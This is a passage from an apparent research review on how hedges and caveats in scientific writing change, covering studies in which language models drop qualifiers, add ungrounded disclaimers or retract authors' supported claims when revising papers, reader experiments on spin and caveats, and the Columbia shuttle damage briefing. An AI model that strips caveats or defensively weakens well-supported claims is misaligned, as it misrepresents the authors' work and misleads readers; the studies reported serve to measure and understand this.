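Hedging increased in medical preprints, so it is not true of every field that scientists now hedge less. Most of the research on lost caveats has been about medicine.

In the AI row, the trend turned down more sharply than in any other group, yet the average for 2023 and 2024 almost exactly matched the old trend. Hedging may have risen at first and then fallen, or most of the fall may have come after 2024. Either way, SciZoom's 22.8% is harder to interpret, since the two studies cover much the same field. If hedging in AI papers was already declining before ChatGPT, SciZoom's comparison would include that decline.

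There is some evidence that hedging was declining elsewhere before ChatGPT was released. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, cites a count of hedges in 2,652 articles from the journal *Science*. Hedges became less common between 1997 and 2021.

Hubarava and Ineichen checked for this kind of drift by refitting the trends as if ChatGPT had come out in an earlier year. The false dates often produced changes in the same direction, but the real date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. They report this check for five features, which don't include hedging. They also list other possible causes, such as machine translation, editorial practices and fashion, and don't attribute the trends to language models.

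In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 37,760 papers on language processing from before and after ChatGPT. To test directly what a model does to a given text, they also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022, using prompts that researchers reported using, such as "Please polish the following text". They did not count hedges as a group, but their word lists include a few.

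| Word | Original passages, per million words | GPT-3.5 versions, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| "usually" | 237 | 33 |
| "possible" | 351 | 159 |
| "mainly" | 151 | 45 |
| "primarily" | 57 | 274 |

The word "usually" also became about a third less common in the published papers. The model caused the drop in the rewritten passages, because nothing else changed. The similar drop in the papers suggests that models were partly responsible there too.

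The last two rows show why such counts need care. GPT-3.5 used "mainly" much less and "primarily" much more, which limits a claim in the same way. Counting only "mainly" would have suggested a loss of caution when the model had mostly chosen a more formal word. In the published papers, the phrase "may be attributed to the" became more than three times as common, so some hedged expressions spread while others declined.

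Word counts indicate that GPT-3.5 removed some qualifiers when given everyday prompts that researchers use to improve a text, and that machine-learning abstracts now contain fewer hedges than they used to. It is unknown how much of that decline such editing explains.

### When a model reads only the abstract

A less cautious abstract matters more when a model has access only to the abstract. Paywalls and copyright keep many full papers out of reach, and Thelwall wanted to know whether abstracts alone would give a model too strong an impression of the findings.

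Thelwall gave GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, the full text of articles from eight journals. The model rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. About 14,000 articles received all three ratings. In six of the journals, which covered subjects from agronomy to healthcare, claims were weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were about equally strong.

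This fits the earlier finding that journalists overstate what scientists discuss under limitations. A reader who stops at the abstract misses the part where researchers are most careful.

But the study did not test the overconfidence named in its title. The model always saw the whole article, so its rating of the abstract may have reflected the other sections, and it never wrote a summary from an abstract alone. The study also reported only whether an article used any hedges, not how many were in each section, and nearly all articles in most of the journals used some. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, reasoning that what matters here is how a model reads the text.

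Access to full papers might help, but it wouldn't be enough. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models full articles, the models' conclusions were still broader than those in the articles.

### Counting unsupported caution

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues studied the opposite of lost caution, where a model makes researchers sound less sure than they were.

The study used 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT. The paragraphs compared the work with earlier research, stated its contributions, analysed results or discussed their meaning. Twelve models revised each paragraph so that it "holds up under peer review". Eight of the models were versions of GPT, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, and the other four came from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model received only the paragraph and a sentence on where in the paper it came from.

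An ungrounded qualification, in this study, is a sentence that restricts or questions a claim without support in the material the model had. It can take any of these forms:

- a statement about what the results fail to show, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish that ..."
- a doubt the source doesn't raise, such as "although training costs may differ"
- a vague limit, such as "in the evaluated settings", that doesn't name the settings

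A limitation that the source mentions doesn't count as an ungrounded qualification. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled every sentence in the originals and the rewrites without being told who had written it. Liao and colleagues then calculated the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. To test the labelling, they planted sentences of known types in the original paragraphs. The model identified 97% of the planted ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and genuine limitations.

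They also listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and tracked what happened to each. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite presented it as false, unproven or true only in a narrower form.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, results | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, discussion | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
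|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
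| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

On average, GPT-6 Astra adds between one and two ungrounded qualifications to a 130-word results paragraph, while the authors include about one in every twenty such paragraphs. The clear rise begins with GPT-5.5. That model and GPT-5.6 Sol each added at least one to roughly half of the results paragraphs. Every GPT version since GPT-5.1 ran with the same high reasoning setting, so that setting can't explain the rise.

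One of the papers introduced a method for finding which words in a text influenced a model's output. The paper attributed one pattern in its results to some datasets being simpler. GPT-6 Astra replaced this explanation with a statement that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret". GPT-5.5, given the same paragraph, added little more than "across the evaluated configurations".

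The retraction rate is less certain than the qualification rate. Two other models repeated the claim tracking on a sample of the rewrites, and both found more retractions than DeepSeek-V4-Flash had. Human annotators found fewer, in a different set of rewrites. But all three models found the most retractions in GPT-6 Astra's rewrites.

### What the request changes

Liao and colleagues also varied the request. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, with the last two requests tested in a later run.

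| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Polish it for a conference submission | 11% | 0% |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

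All twelve models stayed close to the original authors' rate of ungrounded qualifications when asked only to polish the text, but even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. The prospect of criticism seems to matter more than the stakes, since asking models to maximize the chance of acceptance had a much smaller effect. But a model can add them without expecting a reviewer. Asking GPT-6 Astra for scientific accuracy produced about 80% as many ungrounded qualifications as asking it to address a reviewer's concerns.

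The main measure behind the polishing result counts caution that a model adds but not caution that it removes, so a model could have deleted a "possibly" from every paragraph and still scored well. The claim tracking had a category for strengthened claims, but the published results include only the softened, retracted and dropped ones.

Most researchers who use a language model on a paper probably ask it for something like polishing. When Miletić and Falk made requests of this kind, GPT-3.5 dropped "usually" and "possible". The fall in hedging and the defensive writing could both be real, because they may come from different requests and from models released years apart.

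Criticism made the defensive writing worse. In another experiment, each model listed the paragraph's weaknesses and revised it in response, for three rounds. After the first round, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. One model replaced the authors' claim that their network had better stability properties with "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

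Belem and colleagues also ran models on their own output, and found that radiology sentences became more certain with each paraphrase. Their models were only paraphrasing, while the models in this test had to answer a reviewer's objections and could not run new experiments, which explains some of their extra caution. But the test did not force them to withdraw claims, as Claude's much lower rate shows.

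### Was the added caution justified?

A qualification counted as ungrounded in this study can still be right, because the model saw only one paragraph and the rest of the paper might fully support the doubt.

Two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from rewrites that GPT-6 Astra produced when asked to address a reviewer's concerns. The students did not know which model or request had produced the claims. The 58 included all 46 claims that the tracking had marked as retracted and 12 that it had not.

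Both annotators found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims, and they agreed that 28 of those changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. They judged all 20 changes to overstated or contradicted claims to be warranted, and all four changes to well-supported claims to be unnecessary. Both classed only 18 of the changes as retractions, far fewer than the tracking showed, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary.

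When GPT-6 Astra withdrew a claim, it was usually correcting the authors. For example, it withdrew the explanation about simpler datasets, which the paper couldn't support because it never separated the length of the texts from their other characteristics. But GPT-6 Astra also made an unnecessary change to a claim about plain-language summaries from the journal *eLife*. The paper's readability scores confirmed that these summaries simplified the research more than others did, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

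The annotators rated the added qualifications less favorably. They checked 60, most of them added by GPT-6 Astra, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant qualification was accurate but told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim.

That standard suits someone reading the whole paper. A journalist or a model may take only a single paragraph, which is more likely to include a limitation if the paper states it twice. But a reader who sees a disclaimer in every paragraph may start skipping them, including the 16 that were worth having. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

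### AI reviewers and human readers

Liao and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash review the rewrites. GPT-6 Astra's version that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished version, on a scale from 1 to 10, and 1.84 points higher for soundness.

Those two versions differ in many ways, so the researchers also had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from four models' rewrites. The overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Part of the drop could be a penalty for lost content, since the deletions removed about a fifth of the words and the score fell most where Grok cut most. But the score still fell by 0.41 points in the third of cases with the smallest cuts. The AI reviewers seem to have given higher scores for the qualifications themselves, though most of these were probably redundant.

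Four senior PhD students read the same two versions of 20 paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra, though no one saw both versions of any paragraph.

| Rating by human readers | Polished | Addresses a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (out of 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (out of 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (out of 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether the extra caution confused anyone. The ratings came from only four readers and may not apply to other people.

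The AI reviewers and the students disagreed most obviously about clarity, with the AI reviewers giving higher scores to the version that the students found harder to read. Their views on soundness can't be compared, because nobody asked the students whether the claims matched the evidence. The authors seemed less certain, but that isn't necessarily a fault. If most of the retractions were warranted, the polished version was giving readers too strong an impression.

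In Miletić and Falk's study, 20 language-processing researchers compared original passages with GPT-3.5's revisions. They tended to find the revisions clearer and more exciting, and about as trustworthy as the originals. Readers liked the rewrites from a model that had dropped some qualifiers and had difficulty reading those from a model that had added many, but neither study isolated the effect of the qualifiers.

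The AI reviewers' preference also complicates the explanation that training rewards confident answers. Reward models penalized "I'm not entirely sure" in answers to questions, whereas the AI reviewers preferred papers with more qualifications, so whether models favour confidence or caution may depend on the kind of text. If companies trained a writing model on AI reviewers' scores, it could add even more disclaimers. Liao and colleagues advise against using such scores unless someone also checks the qualifications against the evidence.

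### Revising is not summarizing

These results show that language models can make research sound too certain or too cautious, depending on the model, the task and the request. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made conclusions broader, whereas GPT-6 Astra narrowed claims in response to a similar request. But Peters and Chin-Yee tested older models on writing summaries, so we can't tell whether the newer model or the different task explains the difference.

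The defensive rewrites don't overturn the finding that earlier models overgeneralized in summaries. A model summarizing a paper has to leave things out, and qualifiers are easy to omit, whereas these models were revising paragraphs, which they were free to make longer and often did.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* includes one task that is a little closer to summarizing. The models wrote paragraphs from a list of facts about a paper, which included every reported result but none of its authors' interpretations. The request didn't mention reviewers, but GPT-6 Astra still added 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words in discussion paragraphs, while the other eleven models added between 0 and 0.22. The authors' own paragraphs had 0.38, so most models were less guarded than the authors. That comparison is loose, because the authors knew about limitations that weren't on the list, and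 any they mentioned counted as ungrounded.

GPT-6 Astra's caution may not carry over to summaries. A typical request for a summary is more like a request to polish than a request to check, because the user isn't asking the model to question anything. When asked to polish, GPT-6 Astra added no more unsupported caution than the authors had.

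## Experiments on readers: what a lost caveat changes

When a model drops a "may" or adds a needless disclaimer, the change matters only if it affects what readers believe or do. Researchers have tested for such effects by randomly assigning people to read different versions of the same abstract, news story or sentence. Most of these experiments recorded readers' ratings on a scale, and very few recorded what they did afterwards.

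### Spun and neutral versions of the same study

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested 300 clinicians with the cancer abstracts that Yun and colleagues later gave to language models. The clinicians were used to reading research, since they had written trial reports, worked as trial investigators or reviewed French national grants. Half read an original abstract with spin, and half read a neutral rewrite.

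The researchers asked readers to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The average rating was 3.6 when the abstract had spin and 2.9 when it didn't, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the measured difference of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The measured difference was much smaller than the gap for the language models.

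Clinicians who read the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1). Some probably noticed that something was wrong, but on average the spin still improved clinicians' opinion of the treatment. Those who read the spun abstracts were also more interested in reading the full paper, which might have corrected that opinion.

The neutral abstracts differed from the originals in every section, so this trial can't show which changes mattered. In *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017) changed only the conclusion. Both versions stated the primary outcome and its result. Primary care physicians in Japan each read one of five abstracts about psychiatric trials, and the overstated conclusion made almost no difference to how beneficial they thought the treatment was.

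In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues tested patients and caregivers from Inspire, a US-based online health community. They took 30 real news stories with spin and wrote a version of each without it. Ten stories covered animal or laboratory research, ten covered early trials without randomization, and ten covered later randomized trials. Each participant read one story.

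| Readers | Text | Benefit rating with spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians | Abstracts of cancer trials | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| 567 primary care physicians | Abstracts of psychiatric trials | 4.10 | 4.18 | −0.07 (−0.42 to 0.28) |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News of animal or laboratory research | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
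| 300 patients and caregivers | News of early non-randomized trials | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News of later randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

### Why patients changed their ratings more than doctors

The physicians in Japan may have resisted the overstated conclusions because they could see the results. More than 60% said they had relied mainly on the results section, and about 15% on the conclusion. The study's confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 0.28 points, so the effect of an overstated conclusion alone was smaller than the 0.71-point increase in the cancer trial.

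Some of the overstatements were mild, however. One original conclusion reported "strong evidence" that exercise does not relieve hot flushes, then added that it may slightly improve sleep, insomnia and depression. Only 11% of the physicians invited opened the study's website, and those who did may have been unusually keen readers of research. Still, the study suggests that trained readers can discount an overstated conclusion when the main result is next to it, which is rarely the case in a one-sentence summary.

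The effects were much larger on patients (roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations) than on clinicians (about 0.25). Boutron and colleagues suggest two things that might explain the difference: the clinicians had more experience interpreting research, and abstracts contain less spin and more detail about the study.

The news experiments also changed the text more. The researchers rewrote every headline, changed or deleted expert quotes in 18 stories, and added cautions to all 30. Their standard caution for animal and laboratory research was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested at that stage are approved for patients, which nearly answers the question of how likely the treatment is to help.

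These trials compared spun stories with stories that had strong caveats and no spin, so they can't separate the effect of the caveats from the effect of removing the spin. The caveats in real news stories are usually much weaker. Yet readers of the rewritten animal and laboratory stories still gave the treatments 5.8 out of 10, which is very optimistic for research at that stage.

The researchers had also deliberately looked for stories with a lot of spin. They emailed 80,763 members of the community to get 900 participants, most of whom were women over 50. The direction of the effect is convincing, but a typical news story would probably have a smaller effect on a typical reader.

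### Generic, past-tense and hedged findings

Peters and Chin-Yee counted tense changes in AI summaries but did not test whether readers noticed them. Peters and colleagues later tested this in their study of generics, with 432 people and 100 sets of language model responses.

The researchers wrote each of 18 findings from psychology and biomedicine in three forms: as a generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", in the past tense, and with a hedge, either "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw all 18 findings, six in each form. On five-point scales, they rated how broadly each finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to do something with it, such as share it or read more. The researchers called this last rating "impact".

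The table shows how the ratings differed from those for generics, across people and models together.

| Rating | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| How broadly it applies | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Impact | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Peters and colleagues had predicted that generics would score highest on all three scales, but past-tense findings seemed slightly more credible. Although the difference is tiny, the result gives writers no reason to think that a broad claim is more convincing than a past-tense one.

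The effect on breadth is larger, though still modest on a five-point scale. It supports treating a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as more than a matter of style. But this effect is an average across groups, and the published coefficients imply that the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of breadth by about three-quarters of a point and laypeople's by only about a quarter. According to Peters and colleagues, Clelland and Haigh (2025) tested real health headlines and found no difference in breadth between the generic and past-tense versions, but did find one when they added a quantifier, as in "Exercise helps some teens quit smoking". For the public, "some" may be a better way to limit a claim than the past tense.

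A person's rating of how broad a claim is also doesn't show whether they believe it. Someone could decide that "statins reduce heart attacks" is a claim about everyone and still doubt that it is true of everyone. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their question didn't separate interpretation from belief. They also showed each finding as a single sentence, without the context a paper or news story would provide.

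### Laypeople, scientists and models

The same experiment compared groups of readers. The next table shows how far each group's ratings differed from those of laypeople (the 192 participants without a graduate degree) after adjusting for wording.

| Group | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.49 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
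| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Scientists in the relevant fields thought the findings applied less broadly than laypeople did. A psychologist who writes "people overestimate" may therefore not realize how many people the public will think this includes. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, but each group of these experts had only about 20 people.

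Two more of Peters and colleagues' predictions failed. Both models gave higher ratings than laypeople on every scale, the opposite of what the team had expected. Psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished between generic and past-tense findings more sharply than laypeople did, although the team had expected wording to matter least to scientists, who might already read a generic narrowly.

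The models rated them almost the same. By the same rough calculation from the coefficients, putting a finding in the past tense changed their ratings of breadth by less than a tenth of a point. This might help explain why models change tense so freely in summaries. But rating a finding is a different task from summarizing it, and models often drop hedges that they can identify when asked.

Peters and colleagues also asked people and language models how to report a significant, medium-sized treatment effect. Most people (64%) preferred "this study suggests that", and only 6% preferred the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek usually chose the wording most people preferred.

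People preferred a hedge even though hedged findings had scored lower on credibility. The scores were probably lower because some of those findings used "might", which many participants disliked. One objected that a claim with "might" "doesn't need any study at all". The published averages combine "might" with "the study suggests that", so they don't show whether the second phrase lowers credibility on its own.

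### "May cause", "linked to" and "causes"

Readers mostly treat "associated with" and "might cause" as the same claim, whereas scientists use the first for a pattern and the second for a possible explanation. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how strongly one thing seemed to cause another. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, 71 online participants read real and altered headlines about science, politics and sport.

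Readers distinguished three levels:

- direct claims, such as "makes" or "increases", which seemed the most causal
- claims with "can", such as "can increase"
- a weaker group that included "might cause", "linked" and "associated with"

The readers did not consistently distinguish between the phrases in the weakest group, so the Cardiff group later merged steps on its seven-step scale for press releases. Researchers who used a German version of that scale also merged "associated" and "linked" after a pilot test, according to the Cardiff group's replication.

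Changing "associated with" to "causes" therefore alters a reader's understanding much more than changing it to "may cause", so a count that treats the two changes as equal will overstate the effect of the second.

Readers may infer a cause even when a summary keeps the words "associated with". In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that people took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. When the sentence was "X is associated with Y", they tended to infer that Y causes X. A faithful summary can therefore leave readers with a causal belief that the researchers avoided stating. An explicit caveat, such as "this study cannot show cause", at least addresses the inference directly.

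### Does stated uncertainty lower trust?

Adding a caveat can make researchers seem more cautious without making a story less interesting. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) showed people nine shortened press releases presented as news stories. Some ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, some also gave a specific reason, such as the simplicity of the scientists' test, and some had no caveat.

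The general caveat lowered ratings of the researchers' confidence by 14 points out of 100, and the one with a specific reason lowered them by 19. Neither caveat made the stories less interesting. The data were more than eight times as likely if caveats had no effect on interest as if they had one, which is stronger evidence of no effect than a non-significant difference alone. In another experiment, with 99 people, the caveats also made no difference to how easy readers found the stories to understand.

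These results are encouraging for writers, but the test was easy. People always read the caveat right before answering, and its effect might fade with time. Bott and colleagues cite experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, then learned that the closet was empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. A caveat that follows a bold claim could be just as easy to forget.

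The question about confidence also concerned the researchers, not the reader's own trust in the finding. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) asked about trust directly in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*. They had ChatGPT write two versions of ten social media posts about research, one expressing certainty and the other uncertainty. Each of the 292 participants read five certain posts and five uncertain ones.

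People trusted the uncertain posts less, by 0.39 standard deviations, and were less willing to share them, by 0.22. They also expected their followers to find them less interesting. This seems to conflict with Bott and colleagues' result on interest, but they added a separate sentence at the end of a story, while Stavrova and colleagues changed the wording of the claim itself.

They also compared very certain and very uncertain versions of posts. One original post said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. In the certain version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, and in the uncertain one, a study "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. Participants did not rate the original wording, so we can't tell whether the strong language raised trust or the added hedges lowered it.

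Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result, because readers should trust a tentative finding less than an established one. Hedges become a problem when they make people distrust well-supported findings, or scientists in general.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on how stating uncertainty affects trust. Stavrova and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that it sometimes lowered trust slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed as verbal hedges rather than numerical ranges. In some experiments, people saw scientists who admitted uncertainty as less competent but more honest. Peters and colleagues also cite a study in which signs of uncertainty raised trust.

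Little evidence therefore supports the fear that any caveat will destroy trust, although hedging has drawbacks in some settings. The form of the caveat probably matters, since a clear sentence about what a study can't show did well in Bott and colleagues' experiments, while "might" did badly with Peters and colleagues' participants. Too many qualifications can also tire readers, as they did the students who read GPT-6 Astra's defensive paragraphs.

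### From a changed rating to a changed decision

A rating can change without changing a decision. Suppose a doctor would use a treatment only after rating its chance of helping at 5 or more. Raising the rating from 2.9 to 3.6 wouldn't change that doctor's decision, but raising it from 4.8 to 5.5 would. We can't tell from the average effect of spin how many people's ratings cross such a threshold, and doctors also consider costs, side effects and guidelines.

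Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin and found only two that examined its effect on readers' interpretation. One was the trial with cancer abstracts. The other, the only report that dealt with actual decisions, compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's reviews of the same trials, and was not an experiment. The articles on three of the 16 trials contained spin, and the FDA had judged all three trials questionable or negative. The comparison shows that a regulator and a journal article can disagree, but not that spin changed what any doctor prescribed.

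The later experiments have done little to fill this gap. In the three news trials, Boutron and colleagues also asked whether doctors should offer the treatment to patients in the short term, and spin had a similar effect on the answers. That question is closer to a decision, but the answer is still an opinion about a treatment with an invented name. Shinohara and colleagues also called for research on how biased reporting affects clinical decisions.

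The main evidence on real behaviour comes from Twitter. Stavrova and colleagues analysed 2.16 million posts about research and found that, for the same user, posts that sounded one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer retweets. This fits their experiment, but the field data can't show that the wording was the cause, because tentative findings may also be less exciting. Retweets are also weak evidence about weightier decisions, such as starting or stopping a drug.

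Health news may affect such decisions. More than half of the participants in the news trials said they relied on it when making decisions about their health. Bott and colleagues cite evidence that more patients stopped taking statins, against medical advice, after news coverage of the side effects. That evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a missing caveat, however.

There is even less evidence on AI-written summaries. None of these experiments compared the beliefs or actions of people who read a paper's abstract with those of people who read an AI summary that left out the caveats. ChatGPT wrote the posts for Stavrova and colleagues' experiment, but it was told to sound certain or uncertain. Yun and colleagues tested summaries of spun abstracts, but the raters were language models.

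The results for news stories may not apply to AI summaries. LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide has no excited headline or enthusiastic expert, so it might mislead readers less than the spun news stories did. But it also leaves out the trial's results, which most of the physicians in Japan relied on.

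## A case from engineering: the Columbia damage briefing

Few experiments on lost caveats follow readers until they make a decision. Accident investigators can sometimes trace what led to a decision from the slides, recordings and emails they recover. In January 2003, engineers had about a week to judge whether a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia. NASA's managers took their tentative answer as reassurance.

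The foam was insulation from the shuttle's external fuel tank. It broke off 82 seconds after launch on January 16 and hit the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, superheated air got in through a breach in the wing's leading edge, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the fullest account of the days in between and includes transcripts of the managers' meetings.

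### A model built for small debris

Tiles protected the underside of the wing, and panels of a material called reinforced carbon-carbon protected its leading edge. To estimate how deeply the foam might have penetrated the tiles, Boeing's analysts used an equation called Crater. Engineers had developed the original version in 1966 for micrometeoroids and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. NASA mostly used it on launch days, to check whether ice falling from the tank could harm the shuttle. The equation is:

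depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × (foam density)^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ [(tile strength)^(1/4) × (tile density)^(1/6)]

L and d are the length and diameter of the foam, V is the part of its speed perpendicular to the tile, and V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. The constant, 0.0195, comes from experiments rather than theory, so it matters what the experimenters fired at the tiles.

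| | Range covered by tests | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 to 1,920 cubic inches |

The foam's speed and density were within the tested range, but it was far larger than any test projectile. Boeing's two early estimates of its size were 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches, and 20 by 20 by 2 inches, or 800 cubic inches. These are 640 and 267 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The Board later estimated 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times that volume.

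Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because the equation ignores the tile's denser, stronger bottom layer, and because in tests Crater had predicted more damage than the projectiles caused. Engineers therefore called Crater "conservative".

But those tests used projectiles of 3 cubic inches or less. The Board wrote that Crater's precision is unknown outside the tested range. The engineers applied a finding about small debris to a piece hundreds of times larger, so they had already broadened it before anyone made a slide.

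The engineers treated the leading edge similarly. A related equation, calibrated with ice, indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate its panels, and one of the foam's possible paths hit them at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panels would hold. Some were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analyzed the panels further, and the leading edge was the part that failed.

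### What the slide contained

The engineers presented their results at 7:00 a.m. on January 24, using slides from Boeing. One slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its first point was that Crater had overpredicted the penetration of the tile coating. According to its last two lines, the flight conditions were well outside the test data, and the volume of foam was "1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test".

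So the briefing included the caveat and the right numbers, but the reader had to divide one by the other to get the ratio of 640. As in many press releases, the caveat came at the end, under a headline that suggested the opposite.

Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, analysed the slide, and the Board printed his analysis in its report. "Conservatism" in the slide's title describes the choice of model, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the shuttle had a margin of safety. Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

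He also objected to the slide's structure, which spreads 11 short sentences over six levels of headings and bullets, and to its vague wording. "Significant" or "significantly" appears five times, with uses that include describing a result in a barely relevant test, a 640-fold difference and, as Tufte put it, "an amount of damage so that everyone dies". One line reads "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity", where "it" means damage to the tiles. He also complained that the slide writes "cubic inches" in three different ways, though this is unlikely to have misled anyone.

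### Forty minutes, then three

The 7:00 briefing took 40 minutes, and so many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. They told Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission, that they didn't know exactly where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its database. They also told him that their limited analysis did not show a "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's term for a danger to the shuttle or its crew.

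An hour later, McCormack summarized this for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the slides. Linda Ham chaired the meeting.

| Stage | Wording | Treatment of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Last line of the slide | "1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" | Stated with numbers |
| McCormack to the managers | Analysis "does not indicate that there is potential for a burn-through" | Mentions "a lot of uncertainty", but not Crater's limits |
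| Ham's reply | "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage" | None |
| McCormack | No safety-of-flight issue "here yet in anything that we've looked at" | Limited to the cases analysed so far |
| Ham's reply | "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission" | None |
| Support room's log | "there appears to be no safety of flight issue" | One hedge |
| Official minutes | No mention of the foam | None |

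The Board concluded that the uncertainties "dropped out of the information chain" when McCormack condensed the briefing. According to the transcript, though, he did tell the managers that the analysis was unfinished and that the size of the foam, the place it hit and the angle were all uncertain. But he left out the specific reason to distrust the result. He introduced Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool", which would have made it sound more reliable to anyone who didn't know its history.

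Ham then replied twice as though failing to find a danger meant there was none. McCormack answered "Right" both times, and no one at the meeting asked a technical question.

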